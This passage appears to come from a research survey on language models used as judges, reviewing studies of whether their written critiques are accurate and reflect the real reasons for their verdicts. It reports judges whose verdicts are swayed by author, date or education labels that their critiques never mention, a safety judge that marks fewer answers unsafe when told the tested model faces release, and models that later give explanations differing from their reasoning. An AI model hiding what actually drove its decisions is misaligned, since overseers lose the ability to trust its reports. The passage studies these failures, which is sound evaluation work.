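| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |

All five judges reached the right verdict about three-quarters of the time, but they differed enormously in how often their critiques were flawed. Stronger models generally had fewer flawed critiques, and so did models that reasoned at length before answering. An exception was RRM-32B, the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, which reasons at length but was rewarded in training only for its verdicts.

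The difference mattered when Lai and colleagues used RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B as judges to train another model. The model's scores from its judge kept rising in both cases, but on independent tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B improved and the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Across the few judges tested this way, the trained model's performance had a correlation of only 0.37 with the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3, but 0.95 with the share of comparisons in which the judge gave both a right verdict and a sound critique.

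The best judges miss more than half of the reasons people give in one study but write few flawed critiques in the other. Both findings can be true, because a critique can name the fault that decided the comparison and leave out most of the others. That may be enough to explain a verdict, but an issue list built from such critiques would undercount the faults that seldom decide a comparison.

### Rewarding critiques as well as verdicts

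Four research teams tried to improve critiques by including them in the training reward, and all four still required the right verdict. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and the critique contains the decisive reasons, and 0 otherwise. In EnGRICH, a wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1 + 0.5 × Keypoint-F1, so the critique about walks would earn 1.33 with the right verdict. This requirement matters because, when Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, their judge began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

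Lai and colleagues' results on HelpSteer3 show the effect of each reward:

| Judge | Reward in training | Right verdicts | Flawed critiques among right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 72.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict | 72.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict and critique | 73.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and critique | 76.3% | 29.2% |

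Training the larger judge on verdicts alone made its verdicts slightly better and its critiques worse. The smaller judge's critiques did not get worse on HelpSteer3 but got slightly worse on two other sets of comparisons. Rewarding the critique greatly reduced the flaws in both judges' critiques but raised their verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 by less than one point.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar decline. Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.25 to 0.21, while rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 0.37. Verdicts also improved more than in Lai and colleagues' study. Adding the reward for reasons to the verdict reward raised accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, from 70.0% to 79.1% for a judge with 14 billion parameters and from 75.7% to 82.0% for one with 30 billion.

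They also had a model label the flaws in individual reasons. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. After training on verdicts alone the figure was 62%, and with both rewards it was 0.05%. A judge can write a remark such as "Answer A is clear and detailed" with little effort, and training on verdicts alone doesn't penalize it if A wins. A developer learns almost nothing from such a remark about what was wrong with B.

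Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a judge by rewarding critiques whose main arguments resembled a human reviewer's. This improved its verdicts on all seven of their test sets, including HelpSteer3, where accuracy rose from 71.3% to 73.8%. They report that average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores they print for the trained judge average 63.4%, so the gain is probably nearer two points than three. This judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained on verdicts alone. It also wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

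EnGRICH addresses the shortage of human critiques. Li and colleagues trained one model to write key points from 12,000 human critiques, then used it to grade critiques on another 48,000 comparisons that had verdicts but no human critiques. If all eight of the judge's attempts at a comparison are wrong, the judge receives the key points that one of its critiques missed or got wrong and tries again. Unlike the prompts for DeepSeek-GRM's hinted judgments, this prompt doesn't reveal the winner, so the judge still has to work it out.

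Li and colleagues tested the effect of the bonus for good critiques by removing it and keeping the rest of the method. The share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques rose from 28.1% to 34.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 17.1% to 25.8% for Gemma3-12B. Verdicts became less accurate in 13 of 14 comparisons (seven test sets for each model). On HelpSteer3, accuracy fell by about one point for both models.

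All four studies found improvements in both critiques and verdicts, but the improvements in critiques are harder to interpret. The researchers mostly measured critiques much as they had rewarded them, by similarity to reference critiques, and often on the same kind of data. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tested their judge on creative writing, which other people had annotated, its rationale consistency was 0.25, barely above the 0.24 it had before training. Training on verdicts alone had lowered it to 0.17. Also rewarding the critiques seems to have prevented this decline without improving consistency much.

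The critiques also still differ greatly from what people write. Li and colleagues split the judges' critiques and human critiques into single claims and matched them, using only comparisons in which every judge they tested reached the right verdict. EnGRICH's average F1 was 0.18 for Qwen3-4B and 0.19 for Gemma3-12B.

Corrected answers provide more independent evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two judges, one trained with the critique reward and one without it. Each judge critiqued pairs of answers from a small model. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a new answer to each problem, with instructions to change only what the critique called for. On coding problems, 87.2% of the new answers were correct with critiques from the judge trained with the reward, and 82.3% with critiques from the other judge. On maths problems, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%.

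The better judge picked the pairs for both, so the difference should come from the critiques. But when the same judge picked the best of eight answers, without any editing, the scores were already 86.0% and 67.6%, and good critiques added about one point. The other judge's critiques may have damaged some working code.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test with two different editing models and found larger gains with EnGRICH than with three other trained judges. But each judge chose its own pair of answers for editing, so some of the gain could come from better choices rather than better critiques.

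### Judging with a reference answer

A judge that can't tell which answer is correct will struggle to explain what is wrong with either. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a reference answer helps a judge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, which took about an hour each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an older test, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or not sure.

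Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with the human-written one. All five agreed most with the human markers when they had the human reference. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with the human reference than GPT-4o could without it.

A judge's own answer was a good reference only if the judge could solve the problem. When GPT-4o used its own answers to compare pairs, its agreement with the human markers (Cohen's kappa) was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. This seriously limits the method for testing new models, because the questions the judge can't answer are often the ones where the new model's ability is in doubt.

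A wrong reference is worse than no reference. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a human reference edited to be wrong. Such errors also occur by accident. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or faulty reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for their MT-Bench questions.

These results concern verdicts, but a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will probably also praise reasoning that it should have criticized. Giving the judge the correct answer would prevent many of these mistakes, but not all. The better judges in Chirkova and colleagues' study had the correct answers and still matched people's explanations for only about two-thirds of failures. A reference answer also helps less with questions like the one about lunchtime walks, which could have several quite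 different good answers.

### Testing the models that grade critiques

Most of these findings depend on a model deciding whether a critique is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference. Human-written references are scarce because people seldom write down why they prefer an answer, and all four teams that rewarded critiques took theirs from HelpSteer3. If the HelpSteer3 reviewers tended to overlook some kind of fault, judges trained on their explanations might learn to overlook it too.

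Experts also disagree with each other. Wang, Liu and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 pairs of creative texts and removed the pairs on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, all three markers gave the same definite mark to only 54% of answers, although they had reference solutions and the questions were meant to have clear answers. If people differ this much over whether an answer is correct, they will probably differ at least as much over the reasons. So a critique that doesn't match one person's reasons may still be right.

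Lai and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but consider it mostly theoretical, because the strongest models' critiques nearly always match the references. Their argument is weakened by the fact that Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references. For HelpSteer3, it merged the explanations of three human reviewers. The other two datasets had no human explanations, so it was given the winning answer and told to justify it, falling back on tone or formatting if it found no important difference. Some references may therefore contain the superficial reasons that the test is meant to detect.

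Gemini 3 Pro also graded the critiques, and it found the fewest flaws in its own on every dataset. On one of the datasets without human explanations, its verdicts matched people's preferences only 62.7% of the time, less often than the much smaller Qwen3-14B's. Yet it found flaws in just 1.6% of its critiques that accompanied correct verdicts. The test probably measures, in part, how much a critique resembles one by Gemini. A human check agreed well with Gemini's grading (an F1 of 0.90), but it covered only 53 critiques, all by Qwen3-14B.

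Models grade critiques much less reliably without a reference critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues labeled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tested three models as graders. The models either judged each critique directly or compared its main arguments with those of a human reference critique. The table shows how often the models agreed with the labels.

| Grader | Judging directly | Comparing with a human critique |
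|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

With 49 critiques, each one changes a score by about two percentage points, but the gaps are too large to dismiss. GPT-4o mini did much worse than a coin toss when judging directly, perhaps because it approved most of what it read. The comparison is easier because the grader only has to recognize that two texts make the same point.

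That may also be why different graders agree closely when they have human reasons to compare with. Wang, Liu and colleagues calculated rationale consistency with two grading models and got almost identical results. This shows that the choice of grader matters little, though any gaps in the human reasons would affect both graders. GPT-5.5 graded the critiques in the EnGRICH study, and Li and colleagues report no human check of its grades.

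A grader can also become less accurate over time. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict the reward for a critique and used it as a grader while they trained a judge. If they left it unchanged, its accuracy fell as the judge's critiques changed, so they had to keep updating it.

Researchers can measure a grader's errors exactly when a program determines the correct answer. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (November 2026) did this with requests, such as applications for public housing, that were denied under formal rules. A program worked out every reason for each denial, and language models then explained the denials. As the first section described, three judges rated most of these explanations as correct, but their ratings had little relation to whether an explanation was correct. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of the explanations did name a rule that had caused the denial,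 so the high ratings are not themselves a mistake.

A true explanation could also be of little use. One family had too many assets to qualify for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified them. The explanation mentioned only the assets, so if the family followed it, they would reduce their assets, apply again and be turned down because of the home. A critique that names only one of an answer's two serious faults can mislead a developer in the same way.

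The judges did better with a more concrete question. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. Developers could ask a similar question about critiques, such as whether fixing the named faults would make the answer correct. They would still need some cases with known answers to find out how accurately their own grader answers it.

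## Whether the critiques give the judge's real reasons

Even a correct critique may leave out what decided the verdict, such as the order of the answers or a label naming a doctor as an author. Researchers can look for such influences by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and running the judge again.

### How a cue test works

Suppose a judge reads the two answers about lunchtime walks, followed by two added lines that label Answer A as written by an expert and Answer B as coming from an unknown source. The judge picks A and writes a critique explaining its choice. The researcher then swaps the labels, keeps everything else in the prompt the same, including the order of the answers, and runs the judge again. If the judge now picks B, the labels changed its verdict. The researcher also checks whether either critique mentions the labels.

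| | A critique mentions the labels | Neither critique mentions them |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes | The critique may reveal what changed it | At least one critique leaves out something that mattered |
| The verdict stays the same | The mention may have nothing to do with the verdict | Nothing suggests that the labels mattered |

This only works if the judge gives the same output whenever it gets the same prompt. A judge that picks its words partly at random may change its verdict anyway, so the researcher would have to run each version many times.

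A critique can also change when the verdict doesn't. For example, the judge may more warmly praise the answer with the better label. *Faithful or Fabricated?* proposes measures for this kind of drift.

### Influences that a critique may leave out

Labels are convenient to test because a researcher can swap them without touching the answers. The best-known influences on judges are harder to isolate.

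Researchers can detect position bias by reversing the order of the answers. Length bias is harder to detect because longer answers are often better. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore measured how much more often a judge favored the longer answer than people did on the same pairs. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the judges favored longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter ones. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), however, Chen, Chen and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judges in which length bias was negligible.

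Judges also tend to prefer their own text, or text from related models. Those answers might be better, so Mikhailov and colleagues compared each judge's judgments with those of people and six unrelated judges. Most of the judges still favored text from related models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on medical questions, with the largest effects in two GPT models.

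One of those models, Terra, ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. Yet a measure based on raw points made Terra look like the judge most biased against itself. A strict judge can give its own answer fewer points than lenient judges do and still rank it near the top.

Many other things can influence a judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists a preference for specific details such as numbers, which would help Answer B because it says "twenty minutes". *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews evidence that emotional tone, fake references and rich formatting can sway judges. Chehbouni and colleagues add majority opinion and recognizable names.

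A judge can easily describe many of these influences as merits. If length swayed it, it can call the longer answer "more thorough", which may well be true. An author label is harder to present as a merit, so a critique that never mentions the label tells us more about whether critiques give the judge's real reasons.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind. They used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers to requests for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. The labels, all invented, gave each text's source (a human, a language model or unknown, and in some tests an expert), its date (1950 or 2025), or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

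Six judge models chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and reported two figures:

- verdict shift rate: how much the judge's choices changed when the labels swapped
- cue acknowledgment rate: the share of critiques that mentioned the label

These are the results for date labels with five of the judges. A positive shift means that the judge favored the text labeled 2025.

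| Judge | Explanations: shift | Explanations: mentions | Stories: shift | Stories: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 57% | 29% | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, never mentioned the dates either. On stories its shift was 71%, the largest that date labels produced.

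GPT-4o is the clearest case of an unreported influence. The dates moved its verdicts on explanations by 30 points, but none of its critiques mentioned them. Gemma and Qwen mentioned the dates in about half of their critiques of explanations, but their verdicts shifted just as much. When they judged stories, they almost never mentioned the dates, but their verdicts still shifted. So a judge that mentions a cue in one task may not mention it in another.

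Education labels had even larger effects. On stories, they shifted Qwen's verdicts towards the supposedly educated author by 74%, while 13% of its critiques mentioned education. For Llama the figures were 46% and 5.5%. Judges also preferred texts labeled as human to those labeled as a language model's, and on explanations GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18% between the labels "expert" and "unknown". Hardly any critiques mentioned the source. Age labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories by 29% and Qwen's by 20%, and none of the critiques mentioned age.

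Gender labels had little consistent effect, and no critique mentioned them. Ethnicity labels also had little effect, but on explanations Qwen mentioned them in 46% of its critiques and Gemma in 25%. Qwen's shift on explanations was 3% and Gemma's was zero. A judge can evidently mention a label that has no consistent effect on its choices.

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges are more easily swayed on stories than on explanations, but the date labels shifted five of the six judges less on stories. Acknowledgment rates differ more clearly, averaging 10% on explanations and 2% on stories.

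An earlier, smaller study by three of the same researchers, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with source and date labels only, and found no mentions of the labels. Gemini's verdicts shifted less with dates than GPT-4o's did, but on stories they shifted 22% towards the "human" label over "language model". GPT-4o's date results are identical in the two papers, so the later paper doesn't independently confirm them.

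### What the two rates can and can't show

Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. Their tables, however, show the difference in how often the judge chose the first text before and after the swap.

*The Silent Judge* reports the counts behind GPT-4o's 30%. GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72 of 100 pairs when it was labelled 2025 and in 42 when it was labelled 1950, so at least 30 verdicts changed. The total could be as high as 86, with 58 changes towards the newer label and 28 towards the older one, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the difference between the two counts.

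A label's influence may therefore be larger than the published figure. A 2% shift for gender could mean that the labels changed two verdicts, or that they changed 40, with 21 in one direction and 19 in the other. The second seems unlikely with these judges, but it is consistent with the table.

The acknowledgment rate has a different problem because it averages over all critiques, including those for pairs whose verdict didn't change. A faithful critique needn't mention a label that made no difference. This doesn't affect GPT-4o's date results, because none of the 200 critiques mentions the dates, whether or not the verdict changed.

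This matters a great deal for the two exceptions. Gemma mentioned the dates in 92 of its 200 critiques of explanations. If exactly 37 pairs changed verdict, they account for 74 critiques, and anywhere from none to all of those could be among the 92. The published rate is therefore consistent with a judge that always disclosed the dates' influence when they changed its verdict, and with one that never did.

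Low mention rates leave less room for doubt. Llama's education shift on explanations was 36%, and 14 of its 200 critiques (7%) mentioned education. Even if each mention belonged to a different changed pair, at least 22 changed pairs had no mention of education in either critique.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, avoid this problem by looking for mentions of a factor only in cases where changing it changed the decision. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, which are similar to a judge's pass-or-fail decisions. For each factor, they made paired versions of an application that differed in that factor. They called an influence hidden if it was statistically significant and the models cited the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Saying that a factor played no part counted as citing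 it.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In a published pair of applications with identical finances, it rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed that ratio. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

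But models often did cite the factors. For example, the ability to speak Spanish was a hidden influence on hiring for only one model, QwQ-32B. The other six cited it too often for it to count as hidden.

A judge following the prompt in the two label studies was also unlikely to mention a date. The prompt asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen text was better, and when the texts were themselves explanations, it told the judge to consider correctness and clarity. The required format put the choice before the reason, so the reason couldn't have affected the choice.

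One could also object that some of the labels are relevant. If two people explain how vaccines work, one in 1950 and one in 2025, the date is a sensible thing to consider, and so is expertise. That makes the verdicts easier to defend but not the critiques, because a judge with a good reason to prefer recent information could have said so. (It's harder to see why a story should be better for having been written in 2025.)

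### Reasoning judges and newer models

All six judges in the larger study are now old models, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A reasoning judge has much more room to mention a cue.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested one such judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, along with two that don't reason at length. The judges marked 1,520 stored answers as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the researchers added a sentence saying that low scores would lead to the tested model's retraining or shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The largest reported effect was on subtly harmful answers to prompts from HarmBench, a safety test. When the sentence mentioned release, the reasoning judge's share of "unsafe" verdicts on these answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of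 4,560 of its reasoning traces found no mention of the consequences.

The keyword search may have failed, so there is reason to doubt this apparently strong evidence that long reasoning doesn't help. The keywords included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and it would be surprising if thousands of discussions of harmful requests never used any of them.

The added sentence's effect on this judge's verdicts is also uncertain. The judge's wording was partly random, and on WildGuard, another safety test, its share of "unsafe" verdicts rose in 7 of 12 comparisons. If the sentence had little effect, there was little influence to report in the reasoning.

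Newer judges can still be swayed. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that handle both images and text. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 percentage points on average. The open models were affected most, while two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Unlike a false date, an explanation is something a judge might properly consider. The result also concerns the judges' verdicts rather than their critiques.

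Some judges are now agents that use tools to check an answer before grading it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) classifies the cases in which a cue turned an agent's right verdict into a wrong one. Sometimes the agent asserts a fact that its own checks don't support, and sometimes it trusts the cue and reverses its verdict without good reason. It may also skip a decisive check that it ran without the cue. In that case, the critique could accurately describe everything the agent did without telling the reader that the cue had made it stop early.

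### Changing the critique instead of the label

A cue test looks for influences that the critique leaves out. Another test checks whether the faults that the critique names affect the score. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) did this in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* with three open models that judged summaries and stories.

Each judge marked the passages that contained errors, explained each error, rated its severity from 1 to 5, and then gave the whole text a score from 1 to 5. The researchers edited the list of errors and had the judge produce a new score:

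- original score: s ~ M(x, y, c, E)
- new score: s′ ~ M(x, y, c, E′)

Here M is the judge, x is the source or prompt, y is the text under review, c is the criterion, E is the judge's list of errors, and E′ is the edited list. If the score depends on the list, editing the list to make the errors much worse should usually lower the score.

The table shows how often the score changed, from the lowest to the highest result across three judges and three datasets.

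| Edit to the list of errors | Scores that changed |
|---|---|
| Raise every severity rating by 2 | 21–68% |
| Reword every explanation to sound 2 levels worse | 8–60% |
| Do both | 26–79% |
| Add a critical error that covers the whole text | 19–71% |

The scores depend somewhat on the lists, but often much less than a reader would expect. For stories, most scores stayed the same even after the researchers added an error that supposedly ruined the entire text.

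Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that judges respond more to the wording of an explanation than to the severity rating. Their table supports this only when the edits made errors milder. There, changing the wording by two levels altered the score more often than changing the ratings by two levels in seven of nine combinations of judge and dataset. When the edits made errors worse, the ratings had more effect in seven of nine.

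An unchanged score can be reasonable. The judge can still read the text, so it may rightly ignore an invented error, and a text that already has the lowest score can't be scored any lower. Cases in which removing an error lowered the score are harder to excuse. These usually made up 1–3% of the total but reached 18% for some combinations of judge and criterion.

TIGERScore, an earlier judge, avoids the problem by adding up the penalties for the listed errors instead of having a model choose the final score. The list then fully accounts for the score, though the scores agree less well with people's. But a doctor's label could still influence which errors the judge lists, so a judge that passes this test would still need a cue test.

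### What research on reasoning traces implies for judges

A reasoning judge produces a long trace followed by a short critique, and a developer will often read only the critique. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* how a model's explanation can fail to match its trace, although they tested models answering questions, not judges.

They asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the models included Einstein in over 99% of their lists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning that told them to leave Einstein out. Some of these sentences gave a plausible reason, such as the use of Einstein's name in pseudoscience, and others gave an absurd one, such as hatred of humans. Across 50 such questions, Qwen3-235B included the expected item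 in only 7–8% of its answers after the insertion. The researchers then asked why the item was missing.

| Model | Admitted the plausible reason | Admitted the absurd reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The reasoning clearly affected the answers, which supports reading a judge's trace. But the later explanations often gave a different reason, for example that Einstein overshadowed other scientists. A judge might also reject an answer for one reason in its trace and give a more respectable one in its critique.

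These rates may be too low for DeepSeek-R1. After a plausible hint, it kept the expected item in 43.6% of its answers and so had no omission to explain in them, but the reported rates appear to include those answers. If every admission came from an answer that left the item out, its rate would be about 63% instead of 35%.

The trace isn't a complete record either. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gave models wrong hints from supposed authorities. When the hint changed the answer, the models often argued fluently for the hinted choice in their step-by-step reasoning, although they sometimes openly deferred to the authority. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) suggests that a judge that is open about one kind of cue may not be open about cues that reach it in another way.

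A model's final answer can also contradict a sound reasoning trace. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Qwen3-32B faced repeated pressure to abandon correct answers. It gave way less often with reasoning switched on (12.0% of cases instead of 30.1% on one set of questions), but in about half of the cases where it gave way, its reasoning had still reached the right answer. A judge could likewise work out that Answer A is better and then choose B. A developer can easily catch this by checking the trace against the verdict if the trace is available, but many commercial developers don't publish their models' traces.

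Reasoning seems to make some simple explanations more faithful. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two options, such as drugs, described by four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. They fitted a statistical model to earlier choices and used it to infer which attribute most influenced each new choice. The statistical model predicted 80.4% of the new choices, and the attribute that the language model named matched the inferred one 61.0% of the time.

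With reasoning switched on, the match improved for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B in all three subject areas, from 59% to 70% on average. It got worse for the fourth model, Ministral-3-14B, but that model's reasoning version was trained separately.

Only some of the four attributes favor the chosen option, so a model that named one of those at random would often match the inferred attribute. This makes the 61% match rate less impressive than it looks. But the inferred attribute may not be the true cause, and some mismatches may come from errors in the statistical model.

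### What silence about a label proves

Suppose a label changes a stable judge's verdict in a single cue test, and neither critique mentions the label. This result shows only that at least one of the critiques is incomplete.

The reasons in the critique may still have influenced the verdict. Suppose a judge favors answers that are cautious about evidence and also gives some weight to experts. If two answers are almost equally cautious, an expert label could decide the verdict, and a critique that mentioned only caution would be incomplete but not made up. If one answer is clearly better, the same label may not change the verdict. In GPT-4o's date test, as many as 70 of the 100 verdicts may have stayed the same whichever text had the newer date.

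If a critique leaves out something that influenced the verdict, that also isn't evidence that the judge intended to deceive. The judge may have been instructed to write about something else, or the process that writes the critique may have no access to what influenced the verdict. Cue tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

A cue test also doesn't show how faithful the critiques are in an ordinary evaluation, where developers can leave out authors and dates. They can't remove cues such as length and style as easily. If they shorten an answer, they may also remove something useful, which might justify a changed verdict.

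A judge that ignores every irrelevant cue may still miss relevant ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims, changing only the style in some edits and making the claim go further than its evidence in others, much as "proves" does in Answer B. They set the threshold for a changed verdict so that each of the seven judges ignored at least 90% of the style edits. At that threshold, the judges ignored 94.5% of the style edits on average, but changed their verdicts for only 31.9% of the edits that overstated the evidence.

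Developers can use the same idea to test a critique directly. If the critique lists "proves" as a flaw in Answer B, they can replace the word with "suggests" and see whether the score rises. If it doesn't, the overclaim probably mattered less than the critique implied.

Few researchers have run tests like these on judges. Chehbouni and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2025, and the label studies, the test of consequences and the experiment with edited error lists have since begun to fill it. These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, however. For the judges developers use now, there is more evidence about what sways their verdicts than about whether their critiques mention those influences.

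## Making the verdict depend on the written reasons

Cue tests can reveal that a critique left something out, but they don't prevent the omission. Developers can also make the judge's verdict depend more on what it writes. The simplest way is to ask for the critique before the verdict. A stronger way is to have the judge score only from notes it can no longer edit. The strongest is to calculate the score from a list of criteria, so the judge never chooses it.

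### Writing the critique first

A language model writes its text piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what came before. The order of the critique and the verdict therefore determines which can influence the other. If x is the prompt, y the answer, c the critique and z the verdict, the two orders are:

- critique first: c ~ p(c | x, y), then z ~ p(z | x, y, c)
- verdict first: z ~ p(z | x, y), then c ~ p(c | x, y, z)

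In the second order, the verdict is already fixed when the judge starts its critique.

Zhang and colleagues tested critiques written before the verdict, critiques written after it, and a format with no critique. Two judge models, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether stored answers to medical and scientific questions met individual criteria. The answers came from two small models, so there were eight combinations of judge, subject and answering model. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of the eight combinations, critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it than critiques written before.

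Verdict-first judging was also the most accurate of the three formats in five settings. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of three larger models, including GPT-OSS-120B again, so the result doesn't show that people would have agreed. Verdict-first judging recognized more of an answer's merits than critique-first judging did but missed more of its faults, which makes it less useful to a developer who wants a list of faults.

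Greater consistency doesn't mean greater faithfulness, because a judge that gives its verdict first can fit the critique to it. Suppose a label naming a sleep doctor as the author leads a judge to prefer Answer B in the lunchtime-walk example. If the verdict comes first, the judge writes "B" and then something in B's favor, perhaps that it gives specific, practical advice. This counts as consistent because the critique supports the verdict. If the critique comes first, the judge may write that B treats a survey as proof and then choose B anyway. This counts as inconsistent, but it gives the developer a useful sign that something besides the critique affected the verdict. Verdict-first judging may look more consistent partly because it reveals such influences less often.

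A critique written before the verdict can influence it, but may not. The label may already have affected the critique, as when models in the previous section argued step by step for an answer that a supposed authority had suggested. A reasoning judge may also decide on a verdict in its trace before it starts the critique, in which case their order in the final output matters little.

Making a weak judge's verdict depend on its critique may also make the verdict worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. This could explain why, when they used the judges to train other models, verdict-first judging gave the best or joint-best result in 12 of 16 comparisons, with the clearest advantage for the smaller judge.

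### Cue invariance

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple propose a standard for judges that they call cue invariance. A judge meets it if irrelevant information changes neither its verdict nor its explanation while the texts stay the same. If X stands for the texts, C for the cues, r for the verdict and e for the explanation, this means:

- Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)
- E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

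The first line means that the cues don't change how likely each verdict is. In the second, φ is a measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a label, and E is the average. The cues shouldn't change that average either.

The researchers test for cue invariance by having a judge compare two summaries of a document under five conditions. Labels attribute one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program that selects sentences from the document.

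1. Blind: the judge sees no labels.
2. Truth: the judge sees the correct labels.
3. Flip: the researchers swap the labels.
4. Placebo: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that say nothing about their quality.
5. Reveal-After: the judge answers with the swapped labels, then sees the correct ones and may change its verdict.

Blind is the baseline for the others. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, a judge that called every pair a tie and always gave the same reason would pass perfectly.

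### Scoring from locked notes

Tapwal and colleagues' remedy is a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It supports every note with a passage from the document or the summaries, and gives no scores or verdict yet.
2. The procedure locks the notes, so the judge can't revise them to suit a later decision.
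3. The judge uses only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
4. The weighted total of the scores decides the ranking, and the judge adds a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

For summary i, the total is:

total_i = Σ_c w_c × score_c(notes_i,c)

Here c is a criterion and w_c is its weight. The weights are equal unless the developer chooses otherwise.

The researchers tested the procedure with five small open models as judges, on a new collection of 1,000 summaries covering business, literature, maths, science and technology. In most tests, one language model wrote both summaries in a pair as paraphrases with the same content, so neither deserved to win. The researchers compared Proof-Before-Preference with a plain judge, which gave a verdict and a short explanation, and with a structured judge, which they told to consider the same four criteria before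 deciding.

Without labels, the plain judges almost never called a tie, although they could. The structured judges called ties for 71% to 84% of pairs, and the judges with locked notes for 82% to 94%. In the Reveal-After condition, the plain judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when shown the correct labels, the structured judges 76% to 82%, and the judges with locked notes only 5% to 22%. Locking the notes probably helped prevent changes. Calling ties often may also make a judge less likely to change its verdict, but the structured judges called nearly as many ties without labels and still changed most of their verdicts.

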